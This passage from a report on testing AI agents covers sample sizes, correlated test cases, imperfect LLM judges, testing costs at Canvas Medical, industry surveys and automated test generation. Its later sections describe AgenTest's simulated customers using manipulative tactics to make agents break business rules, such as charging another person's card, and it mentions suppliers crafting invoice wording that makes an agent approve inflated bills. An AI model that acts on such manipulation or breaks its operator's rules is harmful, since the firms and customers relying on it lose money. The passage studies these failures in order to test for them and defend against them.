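If the agent passes that many tests without a failure, the firm can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the target error rate, so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures. Early changes tend to have large effects, so this is enough for a developer to see whether a change helped. However, 50 tests without an error are still compatible with one wrong payment in 18.

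Requiring zero failures often rejects good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. A firm can permit some failures if it runs more tests. To show a rate below 1%, it needs 473 tests with one failure permitted and 628 with two. It has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests after a failure until the total looks acceptable gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

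A team that finds a failure will usually want to fix the agent. It then has to start the count again, because the earlier results apply only to the old version. Rerunning the same cases mainly shows that the team has fixed those cases, so the firm needs invoices that nobody used during the repair to make a new estimate.

### When the test cases differ from the work

The formula assumes independent tests, and invoices from one supplier are rarely independent. They share a contract and a layout, so an agent that misreads one will probably misread the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For 300 invoices from 30 suppliers, ten from each, with ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so they count as about 81 independent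 invoices. If all of them pass, the firm has shown a failure rate below roughly 3.6%, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent.

Running 60 invoices five times each also produces 300 results, but not 300 independent tests. The repeats show how consistent the agent is on those 60 invoices. The firm learns more about how the agent handles other invoices by adding new ones, preferably from suppliers that aren't in the test set.

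The failure rate a test measures also depends on its mix of cases. Anthropic advises that tests should mirror the real distribution of tasks, including unusual ones. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of ordinary invoices and 5% of those with amended contracts. If amended contracts make up 10% of the test set, the agent will fail 0.95% of the tests. If the manufacturer then renegotiates with its suppliers and their share of live invoices rises to 40%, the live failure rate will be 2.3%, although the agent has not changed.

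Estimating the failure rate calls for a random sample, which conflicts with the advice to collect disputes and exceptions, the best cases for finding faults. The firm can keep two sets, a random sample for measuring the agent and a collection of hard cases for improving it. It can also record results by type of invoice and recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of invoices changes.

Dishonest suppliers are a harder problem because they don't send invoices at random. If one discovers wording that makes the agent approve an inflated bill, it will use that wording again, and a failure that occurred once in 10,000 test invoices may become routine. A low failure rate on past invoices is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist fraud, which is a reason to keep the guardrails however well the tests go.

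Changes like these show up only in live work, so scoring has to continue after launch. Mercor (2026), a vendor of AI evaluation services, describes a system that runs graders on test cases in a mock environment and also on live tasks after the agent finishes them. A live invoice has no known answer to grade against, so although a program can check that the payment matches the contract price the agent recorded, someone still has to read some of the contracts to check that the recorded price is right.

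### Long tasks and repeated tasks

Errors compound much further over 100 steps than over the four in Benthall and Clark's example. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, as that example assumes, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task correctly 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

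It takes 29,956 tests to show that a single step fails less than 0.01% of the time, but only 299 to show that the whole task fails less than 1% of the time. Testing the whole task also requires no assumptions about how errors combine or whether the agent catches them. Tests of single steps are still useful for finding where a task went wrong.

When an agent attempts the same task k times, Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (pass@k) from the chance that all of them do (pass^k). An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. With ten attempts, the chances are almost 100% and about 6%.

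The higher figure is relevant only if someone can easily recognize a good attempt. A programmer whose agent writes ten versions of a function can run the tests and keep one that passes. An accountant with ten drafts of a letter has to read them, and nine wrong payments do harm even if the tenth is right. For the invoice agent, the firm should look at consistency. If an agent handles a supplier's monthly bill correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 89% chance of going a year without a mistake.

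### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far, we have assumed that every test is scored correctly. An LLM judge sometimes fails good outputs and passes bad ones, and the firm can measure how often by having the accountant score a sample of the same outputs. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

The outputs that the judge passes are a mixture of good ones, which it passes at the rate of its sensitivity, and bad ones, which it passes by mistake at a rate of 1 − specificity:

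> observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

> true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 93% of the supplier letters. The true pass rate is then (0.93 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.73 / 0.75, or 97.3%. Out of 1,000 letters, about 973 are good and 27 are bad. The judge wrongly passes 5 of the bad letters and wrongly fails 49 of the good ones, so more than two thirds of the 70 letters it rejects are good.

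The corrected pass rate of 97.3% is uncertain, partly because it depends on the judge's sensitivity. The same calculation would give a true pass rate of 100% if the sensitivity were 0.93 and 93.6% if it were 0.98. The accountant would have to score about 450 good letters to measure a sensitivity of about 0.95 to within two points either way. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, a test of 300 letters would leave a margin of almost four points on either side of 97.3%.

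The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new outputs as on the sample the accountant scored. The judge at Scale AI that could not see charts would have had different error rates on memos with and without charts. A result above 100% may be due to chance or to a change in the judge's error rates.

When failures are rare, using the judge to sort outputs is often better than estimating a failure rate from its scores. The accountant rereads the 70 rejected letters and finds about 21 that are really bad. She then reads a random sample of the 930 accepted letters to estimate how many bad ones the judge missed. Rechecking the rejections also makes it practical to use the judge in a test that allows no failures. Without rechecking, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 would make that test almost impossible to pass, because it would wrongly reject about 15 of 299 perfect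 letters. Even with every rejection rechecked, the firm would need 373 tests rather than 299 to show a failure rate below 1%, because the judge catches only 80% of bad letters.

Anthropic's advice to prefer many automatically scored cases to fewer hand-scored ones therefore has a limit. More cases reduce random error, but they don't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### What testing cannot show

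Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants reached the limits of testing decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates such systems require. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

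Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. One is to repair each fault as it appears and predict the failure rate from the trend. They applied this to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

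The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson compared 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. The same problem can arise when a firm has a second language model check the first. If each is wrong on 1% of invoices independently, both are wrong on 0.01%. If half of their errors fall on the same invoices because the contracts are confusing, both are wrong on 0.5%.

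Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. An invoice agent fits fairly well, because a firm can run many copies of it overnight on saved invoices. But Butler and Finelli add that a tester also has to determine whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. For the invoice agent, an accountant would have to spend time checking each case.

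Littlewood and Strigini, of City University London, made a similar argument in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they judged that its basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but its value was now limited by whether anyone could fully trust the test equipment and the program that scores the results. The corrupted documents at Scale AI are a recent example of this problem. If a firm's checking program overlooks wrong totals, passing 30,000 tests would not show that the totals are right.

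According to Littlewood and Strigini, the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They reject the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses that many readers had taken from the 1993 paper. They also defend estimating failure probabilities for design faults, which some engineers consider a waste of effort and an invitation to self-delusion. They argue that the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody puts a number on it, and that a calculation is useful if it reveals weak grounds for confidence. But the sceptics have a point about how people use such numbers. Strigini himself, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), describes expensive analyses of improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

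Most office work doesn't need the reliability standards used for aircraft. A firm can show by testing that an invoice agent fails less than 1% of the time or, with more effort, less than 0.1%. But it would take about three million tests without a failure to show that the agent will send a very large payment to a fraudster less than once in a million invoices, which isn't realistic. The firm needs something besides testing for failures that are rare and very costly.

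The firm can block the agent from changing bank details by restricting its permissions. It then only has to check a setting in ordinary software, rather than estimate how often the agent would try to make such changes, but a person has to make them.

A firm can also have programmers prove a property mathematically, for example that the payment software never releases more than $10,000 without a signature. A proof covers every possible input, including those no tester thought of. But it requires an exact statement of the property, and nobody has one for "reads the amendment correctly". The proof also applies to a formal model of the software, so the firm must check that the real system matches the model. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

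The remaining option is to release the agent in stages. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start operating under less strict requirements, with an open decision about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the accountant checks the agent's first 299 recommendations, drawn from the full range of invoices, and finds no errors. The agent's failure rate is probably below 1%, so the firm lets it pay invoices of up to $1,000. At a 1% failure rate, the next 3,000 invoices would include about 30 wrong payments, worth at most $30,000 in total. If an audit of those payments finds no errors, the rate is probably below 0.1%, and the firm can raise the limit to $10,000. At that rate, the next 3,000 invoices would include about three wrong payments, again worth at most $30,000 in total.

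The audit has to look carefully for errors, because a duplicate payment that nobody notices counts as a success. Invoices above $1,000 may also have more complicated contracts, so the good record on small invoices only partly applies to them. The accountant should check the first few hundred larger payments before they go out, as she did at the start.

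## What does the work cost, and how much of it do firms do?

Judging a few hundred test cases can take an expert weeks. When Canvas Medical, which sells software for patient records, tested one of its agents, clinicians' time made up nearly four fifths of the recorded cost. Few firms in recent surveys test so thoroughly. Many limit what the agent can do and have people check its work instead.

### How Canvas Medical wrote its tests

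The agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a patient's visit and updates the record as the conversation goes on. It transcribes the audio and turns each item that needs recording into one of a fixed set of entries, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. A single rubric would not work for all notes, because the standard for a good note depends on the patient and the kind of visit. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each of 823 cases. Of these, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients. The company made up the other 87 to cover situations that were scarce in the real cases, such as serious mental illness.

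For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes written by different versions of the agent, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric, typically with five weighted criteria. A second clinician did the same independently, so each case had two rubrics.

An LLM judge scores a note from 0 to 1 on each criterion, so a note that covers half what it should can earn half the points for completeness. The note's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on the criteria.

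Before accepting a rubric, the company had the judge score the best note three times and the worst note three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. For example, a rubric would pass if the best note scored 88, 85 and 90 and the worst scored 60, 72 and 65, because 85 is higher than 72. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and only a little over half passed.

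This rule catches, with little work, a rubric that a judge can't apply consistently. A rubric that passes reproduces its author's preference between two notes, but that preference may be wrong, and the rubric may miss errors that neither note contained. Clinicians often disagreed. When the two rubrics for a case were used to rank the same ten notes, the typical correlation was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version of the agent, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rule also makes clinicians choose a winner even when the notes are equally good, and one complained of having to find "a distinction without a difference".

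### What the tests cost

The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months, including their training. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, list this time beside the computing costs. Valuing it at $100 an hour, the rate in the paper on rubrics, gives the following bill:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 919 hours of clinicians' time | $91,900 |
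| Computing to prepare 823 cases | $320 |
| Computing for a comparison set of model-written rubrics | $14 |
| Computing to write about 57,000 notes with seven versions of the agent | $15,000 |
| Computing to score those notes | $10,000 |
| Total | $117,234 |

That is about $142 a case, and 78% of it is clinicians' time. The total would be about $71,000 at an hourly rate of $50 and about $209,000 at $200. A firm that uses its own staff should also count the value of the work they would otherwise have done, which may be more than their wages. For example, having an accountant write tests costs the firm more in the last week of the financial year than in a quiet month.

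Shah and colleagues put the average effort at 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50, per accepted rubric. This figure is too low for budgeting because it is averaged over all 3,108 accepted rubrics, and the company used only 1,646 of them. The total effort comes to about 33 minutes per rubric used and 67 minutes per case.

The $117,000 also excludes building the testing system, changing the agent between versions, connecting it to the record software, and managing the project. Nor does it cover checking that the transcripts no longer identified patients or looking into comments from doctors who used the agent. The full cost was therefore higher, perhaps much higher, since engineers' time is expensive too.

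Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical, which paid for the work, and the other five helped to write the rubrics, so their description of the method as "extremely cost-effective" is open to bias. The cost figures are less so, because the hours come from the clinicians' weekly logs and the computing costs from token counts and billing records.

For this money, the company learned which of its changes worked. Three rounds of changes to the instructions, guardrails and data formats left the median score at about 84%. When the company moved to newer models, the score rose to about 95%. Another version sent the simpler steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20% to 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Without the tests, the company could easily have kept rewriting instructions that were not the problem.

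It did not learn the agent's failure rate. Even in the last three versions, about a quarter of the scores were at or below 81%, and work can score high despite a serious mistake, as happened with the wrong totals at Scale AI. The real cases also average more than four per patient, so they provide less evidence than 736 independent tests would. A hospital that wanted to know how often the agent records a wrong dose would have to set a pass-or-fail standard for doses and pay for more expert time.

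### Other records of experts' time

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effort for a very different kind of work. Its test has 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as adding a shape to a diagram without disturbing the rest of the slide. Language models drafted a rubric for each task, including the code for its checks. Six experts then revised the drafts, swapped them, and revised them again, testing each rubric on partly finished attempts. This took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes a task, which would cost $15,000 at $100 an hour.

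The 150 hours cover only the rubrics. The same six people had also chosen the 120 tasks from 471 candidates a language model had proposed. They then made two to four solutions of varying quality for each of 30 tasks, to test whether the rubrics would rank them in the intended order. The rubrics did well, with a correlation of 0.77, but the test still found faults that two rounds of review had missed.

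The clinicians spent 67 minutes on each case and the PowerPoint experts 75 minutes on each task. The times are close partly by coincidence, because the clinicians wrote two rubrics for each case and the PowerPoint experts finished one. Still, a firm whose agent produces open-ended work could reasonably start by budgeting an hour or more of expert time per test case. Larger projects are harder to compare. OpenAI enlisted 262 physicians for HealthBench, its 2025 test of medical conversations, but we can't work out from a headcount how long they worked or what they earned.

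Records from other industries are even vaguer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use. Two of them, one automating insurance work and the other diagnosing failures in computer systems, spent months collecting and labelling data for their tests. The teams also said that running even the most powerful models cost a negligible amount compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. That comparison covers daily use, but computing was more than a fifth of the recorded cost of testing at Canvas Medical, which ran each version of its agent ten times on every case.

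Tests for the invoice agent should be cheaper than any of these because a program can check most of the results and the accountant has already decided the cases. If she needs ten minutes to confirm each decision and record what the payment system should contain, 299 invoices will take her about 50 hours, or $5,000 at the clinicians' rate. The letters to suppliers need rubrics. At 67 minutes each, 50 letters would take 56 hours, more than all the invoices. The ten-minute figure is a guess, but the comparison suggests that the firm should be selective about which open-ended outputs it gives the agent. A fixed template for the letters with blanks for the invoice number and amount would remove most of that work.

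### Costs that recur

Once the rubrics existed, Canvas Medical could test a new version of its agent for about $3,600 in computing, without calling the clinicians back. A company that tested a new version every month would spend about $43,000 a year. It could cut that to roughly a tenth by producing one note per case instead of ten, but it would learn less about how much the notes vary between runs.

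The tests also need upkeep. Suppose the finance director lowers the castings supplier's allowance for extra goods from 2% to 1%. The recorded answer is now wrong in every saved case with an excess between those figures, and an agent that follows the new rule will fail those tests. The accountant has to find those cases and decide them again, which is faster if each test lists the rules it depends on. A renegotiated price causes less trouble, because each saved invoice comes with the contract in force at the time.

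Live use also reveals failures that nobody wrote a test for. Over about three months, doctors sent Canvas Medical 107 comments on Hyperscribe. In one, a doctor reported that the agent had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The team traced this kind of error to vague instructions about who was speaking. It rewrote the instructions and changed its transcription service, and the complaints dropped. Another user found that a paused recording could not be stopped without resuming it first, a fault that no rubric for notes would have found.

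Tests also become less useful as an agent improves. In the last three versions of Hyperscribe, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, so a better version could not score higher on those cases. To keep comparing versions, the firm then has to pay experts for harder cases.

Model upgrades are the least predictable expense. Canvas Medical's largest gain came with an upgrade, but Pan and colleagues found that a team's instructions and tests become fitted to a particular model's behavior, so a newer, more capable model can break an agent that worked. For this reason, one team that builds software tools had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. Teams that had considered training a model on their own data said they would have to repeat the training with each new version, and most relied on written instructions instead.

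Those instructions also grow. Of 33 deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, about 12% had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. Interviews suggested that instructions get longer over time as teams add exceptions and guardrails. An accountant who changes one rule in a document that long has to look for others that contradict it.

The software around the model can also make a large difference. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 94 tasks from seven companies. The model scored 64.4 out of 100 in one commercial agent product and 53.5 in another. In the paper's survey of 27 companies that make AI products, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update had improved their product.

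Working out what caused a failure adds to the expense of finding it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Some had plenty of test results but could not use them to make improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the search for documents or the model itself. Canvas Medical avoided much of this problem by recording what the agent produced at each stage. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a log of the contract it found, the price it read and the comparison it made. If the log shows the right price but the payment is wrong, the accountant can look for the error in the steps after the agent read the price.

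### How firms get by with few tests

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with expected results, like Canvas Medical's 823 cases. They relied instead on monitoring, comments from users, and trials that gave different users different versions of the agent. Four of the other five teams had built their benchmark set from material they already had, such as logs and support requests, and only one had asked experts to label cases from scratch.

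The researchers also ran a survey, which received 306 responses between July and October 2025. They based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the headline figures rest on fewer than 86 answers. The finding that 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes is based on 60 answers. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and 74% of them, or about 23 people, said they rely on human evaluation. They could choose several methods, and 52% also chose LLM judges. These answers show that human checks are common, but they can't establish the claim in the paper's summary that agents "depend primarily" on them.

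The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and towards agents good enough to deploy, so it mostly leaves out firms that tested too little and then gave up. The data also predate the models of late 2026, which can work for much longer without help, so the limit of ten steps may be out of date. The reasons teams gave for not testing more will probably hold for longer. Their customers each wanted something different, public test data did not exist in regulated fields, and it often took a long time to find out whether the agent was right. The insurance team, for example, learned of a mistake only when it led to a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

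These teams made up for missing tests mainly by giving the agent less room to do harm. Sixteen of the 20 fixed the order of the steps in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each step but not which step comes next, so its owners don't have to test whether it would choose a sensible order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated copy of the system with strict automatic checks.

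Six teams gave their agents read-only access. The agent that diagnoses computer failures writes a report and proposes a remedy, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of the engineer's time. If the agent could change the live system, the same mistake might take a service offline, so the company would need much stronger evidence before allowing such changes.

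Another precaution is to give an agent to the firm's own staff first, because employees can ask a colleague about a strange answer that a customer might act on. In the survey, employees were the main users of 52% of deployed agents, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Many teams don't take this precaution. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 served other companies, though their agents typically assisted an expert who had the final say.

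Managers describe similar limits. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It found that 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 6% fully trusted them to run core business processes. The survey's sponsors, an automation company and Amazon's cloud business, have no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of agents.

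These limits can make sense for a small firm. At three minutes a check, Canvas Medical's 919 hours would cover about 18,000 human reviews, which may be more than a small clinic's agent would need in a year. But review time grows with the number of tasks, and a narrow, supervised agent saves less work than one that can finish the job.

If nobody records what the reviewers decide, the firm also has no measure of how often the agent fails. After a year of correcting the agent, the accountant may feel that it rarely makes mistakes, but she will have no failure rate to show a finance director who wants to raise the payment limit. Pan and colleagues saw teams in several industries build up test sets from reviewed work. The teams began with a few questions with known answers, collected real interactions, and had experts review additions to the set.

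Van der Maden and colleagues defend informal testing more strongly. They found that many of their interviewees relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. They see these checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies, and argue that researchers should support them rather than replace them. Their argument is persuasive for qualities such as humour or tone, which experts can recognise more easily than define, but it is a poor reason to skip tests of whether an agent paid the contract price.

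Who does the informal testing also matters. In the survey by Lu and colleagues, 70% of the 27 companies left testing to developers as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria for success. A developer can tell that the invoice agent has stopped working, but is less likely to notice that it has paid for goods under the wrong amendment.

### What the 2026 surveys add

More recent surveys also find that testing lags behind use, although several come from companies with a commercial interest in that finding. QualiZeal, which sells software testing, and the research firm HFS surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at large US companies. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports the results, including that 37% of the companies with AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality. The survey covered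 generative AI in general, which includes chatbots and writing aids that may need less testing than an agent. Companies without "purpose-built" testing may also test their AI with the methods they use for other software. The 37% figure is stronger evidence of a gap, since someone has to be responsible for quality under any method.

Dynatrace, a vendor of monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. But according to APMdigest's account of the same survey, only 47% of organisations listed human review of outputs among their validation methods. These figures could both be right if the organisations that review outputs also make most of the decisions, or if respondents counted a click on "approve" as verification but not as review. The 69% suggests that human checks are still common, but it is too uncertain to use as a measure of how many decisions people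 actually examine.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has surveyed its readers about testing in several waves. Its best-known result concerns organisations that deploy autonomous agents. As Plumb (2026) explains in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, it combines those that already let some changes go live on the basis of automated tests alone with those building systems to allow this within a year. Their combined share fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, when 32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it.

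The question covers releasing code and other changes to live systems, not whether a person checks the agent's everyday work. So a company could answer yes even if its accountant still signs every payment.

The June figure comes from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the size of the July sample from a summary by Renascence:

| 2026 survey | Respondents | Allow unreviewed changes or are working towards it | Had an agent pass internal tests and then fail customers |
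|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | About two thirds | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The July figure may have been unusually high, which would make the underlying fall smaller than 19 points. The percentages may also have different bases. The August figure of 56% leaves out organisations without autonomous agents, and across all 140 respondents the share was 47%. Each wave surveyed different, self-selected respondents. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The August respondents were clearly more cautious than the July ones, but it is much less certain that companies in general changed their minds within a month.

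The last column counts organisations with at least one such failure in the past year, so it isn't strong evidence that tests don't work. An agent that fails on one task in 1,000 and handles 100,000 tasks a year will fail about 100 times, so almost any busy company should expect to answer yes. The answers would be more useful with the number of tasks and the size of the losses.

Companies could collect some of that information by checking the agent's work after launch, but in VentureBeat's June results only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live output, and 17% had no dedicated testing tool. When asked in August which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, 26% chose live monitoring tools, and 21% chose automated testing.

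## Can AI do the specifying and testing more cheaply?

Language models can now draft rubrics, test cases and mathematical proofs for a small fraction of what experts charge. They save the most money when the standard of success is already written down, for example in a transcript, a policy or an older test. When only an expert, such as an accountant, knows the standard, the expert still has to supply it, and somebody has to check that the model hasn't invented one.

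### Rubrics at two cents each

Canvas Medical's clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, and the company had OpenAI's o3 language model write one for each case from the same transcripts and patient records. The model's rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's.

To compare the two kinds of rubric, Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank the same ten notes for a case. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of notes in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

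| Versions of the agent | Agreement between two clinicians | Agreement between a clinician and the model |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

In the last three versions, the model agreed with a clinician about as well as two clinicians agreed with each other. But that standard is low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.44 means that two rankings put 72% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

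The clinicians also agreed less than before, probably because most of the later notes scored near the top and were hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues argue that this bunching can't fully explain the drop, because agreement with the model held steady or rose. They attribute the rest to better model-written rubrics. However, o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics can't have improved between versions. Only the notes changed, and it isn't clear why the newer ones suited the model's rubrics better.

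Some of the agreement may also come from the set-up, because one scoring model applied both kinds of rubric and every rubric had to include criteria on completeness and repetition. Two rubrics can also rank notes alike for different reasons, so these results don't show that a model's rubric would catch a wrong dose that a clinician's rubric would catch.

The model's rubrics covered only fidelity (whether a note accurately records what was said), not whether the treatment was right. A model is well suited to writing criteria for fidelity because the transcript and the patient's record contain almost everything it needs. For the letters to suppliers, a model could use the contract to write criteria for the amount and the amendment. But the contract would not show that the firm is about to renegotiate with this supplier and wants a softer tone, so the model's criteria would leave that out.

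Shah and colleagues recommend using model-written rubrics for broad coverage and clinicians' rubrics as the baseline for checking them. If clinicians had written rubrics for only 100 of the cases, at 67 minutes a case, they would have needed about 112 hours instead of 919, and the cost would have fallen from $91,900 to about $11,200. Nobody yet knows what proportion of the rubrics experts need to write.

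Rubrics for code cost more because an agent has to explore the existing program before it can write them. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, put the typical cost at $0.25 per rubric, plus half a cent for a judge to score each patch (a proposed change to the code). They compared the scores of 7,291 patches with the results of running each task's tests. When one patch passed and another failed on the same task, the passing patch had the higher score about 83% of the time.

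Rubric scores are good enough to help a firm compare two coding agents, but too unreliable to justify approving a single patch. Of the patches that failed their tests, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, though some of these may have been good patches that a faulty test rejected. When a model wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by an average of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm should therefore compare only patches that it scored with the same rubric.

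### Turning a policy into tests

A rubric scores an output, but the firm also has to find the situations in which the agent goes wrong. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of that search. In its opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions required it to identify the user, and its tool required a reservation number, but neither required the reservation to belong to the user.

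AgenTest starts from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. A language model extracts the rules in them and adds others based on the kind of business, such as a rule that one person can't change another's booking. It then removes duplicates and any added rule that depends on information the agent's system doesn't hold.

Next, the model splits each rule into separate situations and writes each one in a fixed form. For the invoice agent, one might read:

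> Given an invoice that quotes another supplier's contract number, when the agent processes it, then it must not approve the payment.

The splitting needs some care. The airline allows a customer to cancel if any one of four conditions holds, for example if the booking is less than 24 hours old. A test of whether the agent refuses when it should must therefore make all four conditions false. If only one is false, the airline might still permit the cancellation.

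AgenTest then sets up the situation in a copy of the airline's database, and a second model plays the customer. The simulated customer uses tactics from a list of 67, such as agreeing to a change before the agent has given the details, or narrowly missing a condition. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the agent's actions and the data, and an LLM judge checks the conversation. The judge must quote its evidence, and software confirms that the quotation is in the transcript.

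Quan and colleagues used AgenTest to write 551 specific rules for airline, retail and telecom agents from a public benchmark, and 88% of the rules were correct. All the rules drawn from tool descriptions were correct, compared with 91% of those from the instructions and 81% of those from the model's general knowledge. Of the 66 incorrect rules, 30 had no basis (one prohibited post-office-box addresses, for example), 19 contradicted the agent's own documents, and 17 left out a condition. An accountant who spent a minute checking each of the 551 rules would finish in about nine hours. The work would be tedious, and the invented rules are plausible enough that a tired reader could miss them.

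The agents broke 89 of the rules when they ran on one language model and 121 when they ran on another. Three existing testing methods together found 26 and 49 broken rules, respectively. The tactics mattered most, since agents running on the first model broke only 6 rules when the customer was cooperative.

In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state of the database did not show it. An agent that changes a booking before the customer agrees can leave the same record as one that waits, so checking the outcome can't replace checking the transcript.

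Half of the rules that the first model broke were not in the agent's documents. A firm can fix this by writing the rules down or building them into the tools. Agents also found missing rules the hardest to spot in *SLR-Eval*. AgenTest may do better because it goes through the tools one at a time and checks what could make each action improper.

The method still needed two researchers to read every run and decide which violations were real. The automatic checks flagged 195 of the 1,512 runs on the first model, and the researchers confirmed 161 of these. Judging by their figures, the checks missed only about two violations, so a firm could probably read only the flagged runs and a sample of the others. It would also need a copy of its payment system that it could reset after each test.

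Both models were small and fast, and stronger models may break fewer rules. AgenTest tested one rule at a time, and it missed violations that the other methods found, 20 on the first model and 25 on the second. Most of these were in long conversations with several requests. Its results also can't be used as a failure rate, because the tests are designed to find violations.

### What a proof leaves open

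A mathematical proof covers every case, while tests cover only a sample, but proofs used to take years. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Few people can do this work. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) observe that firms use agents in far more fields than there are experts in formal methods, the mathematics of specifying and proving what software does. They don't give the number of experts, but presumably most accounts departments don't have one.

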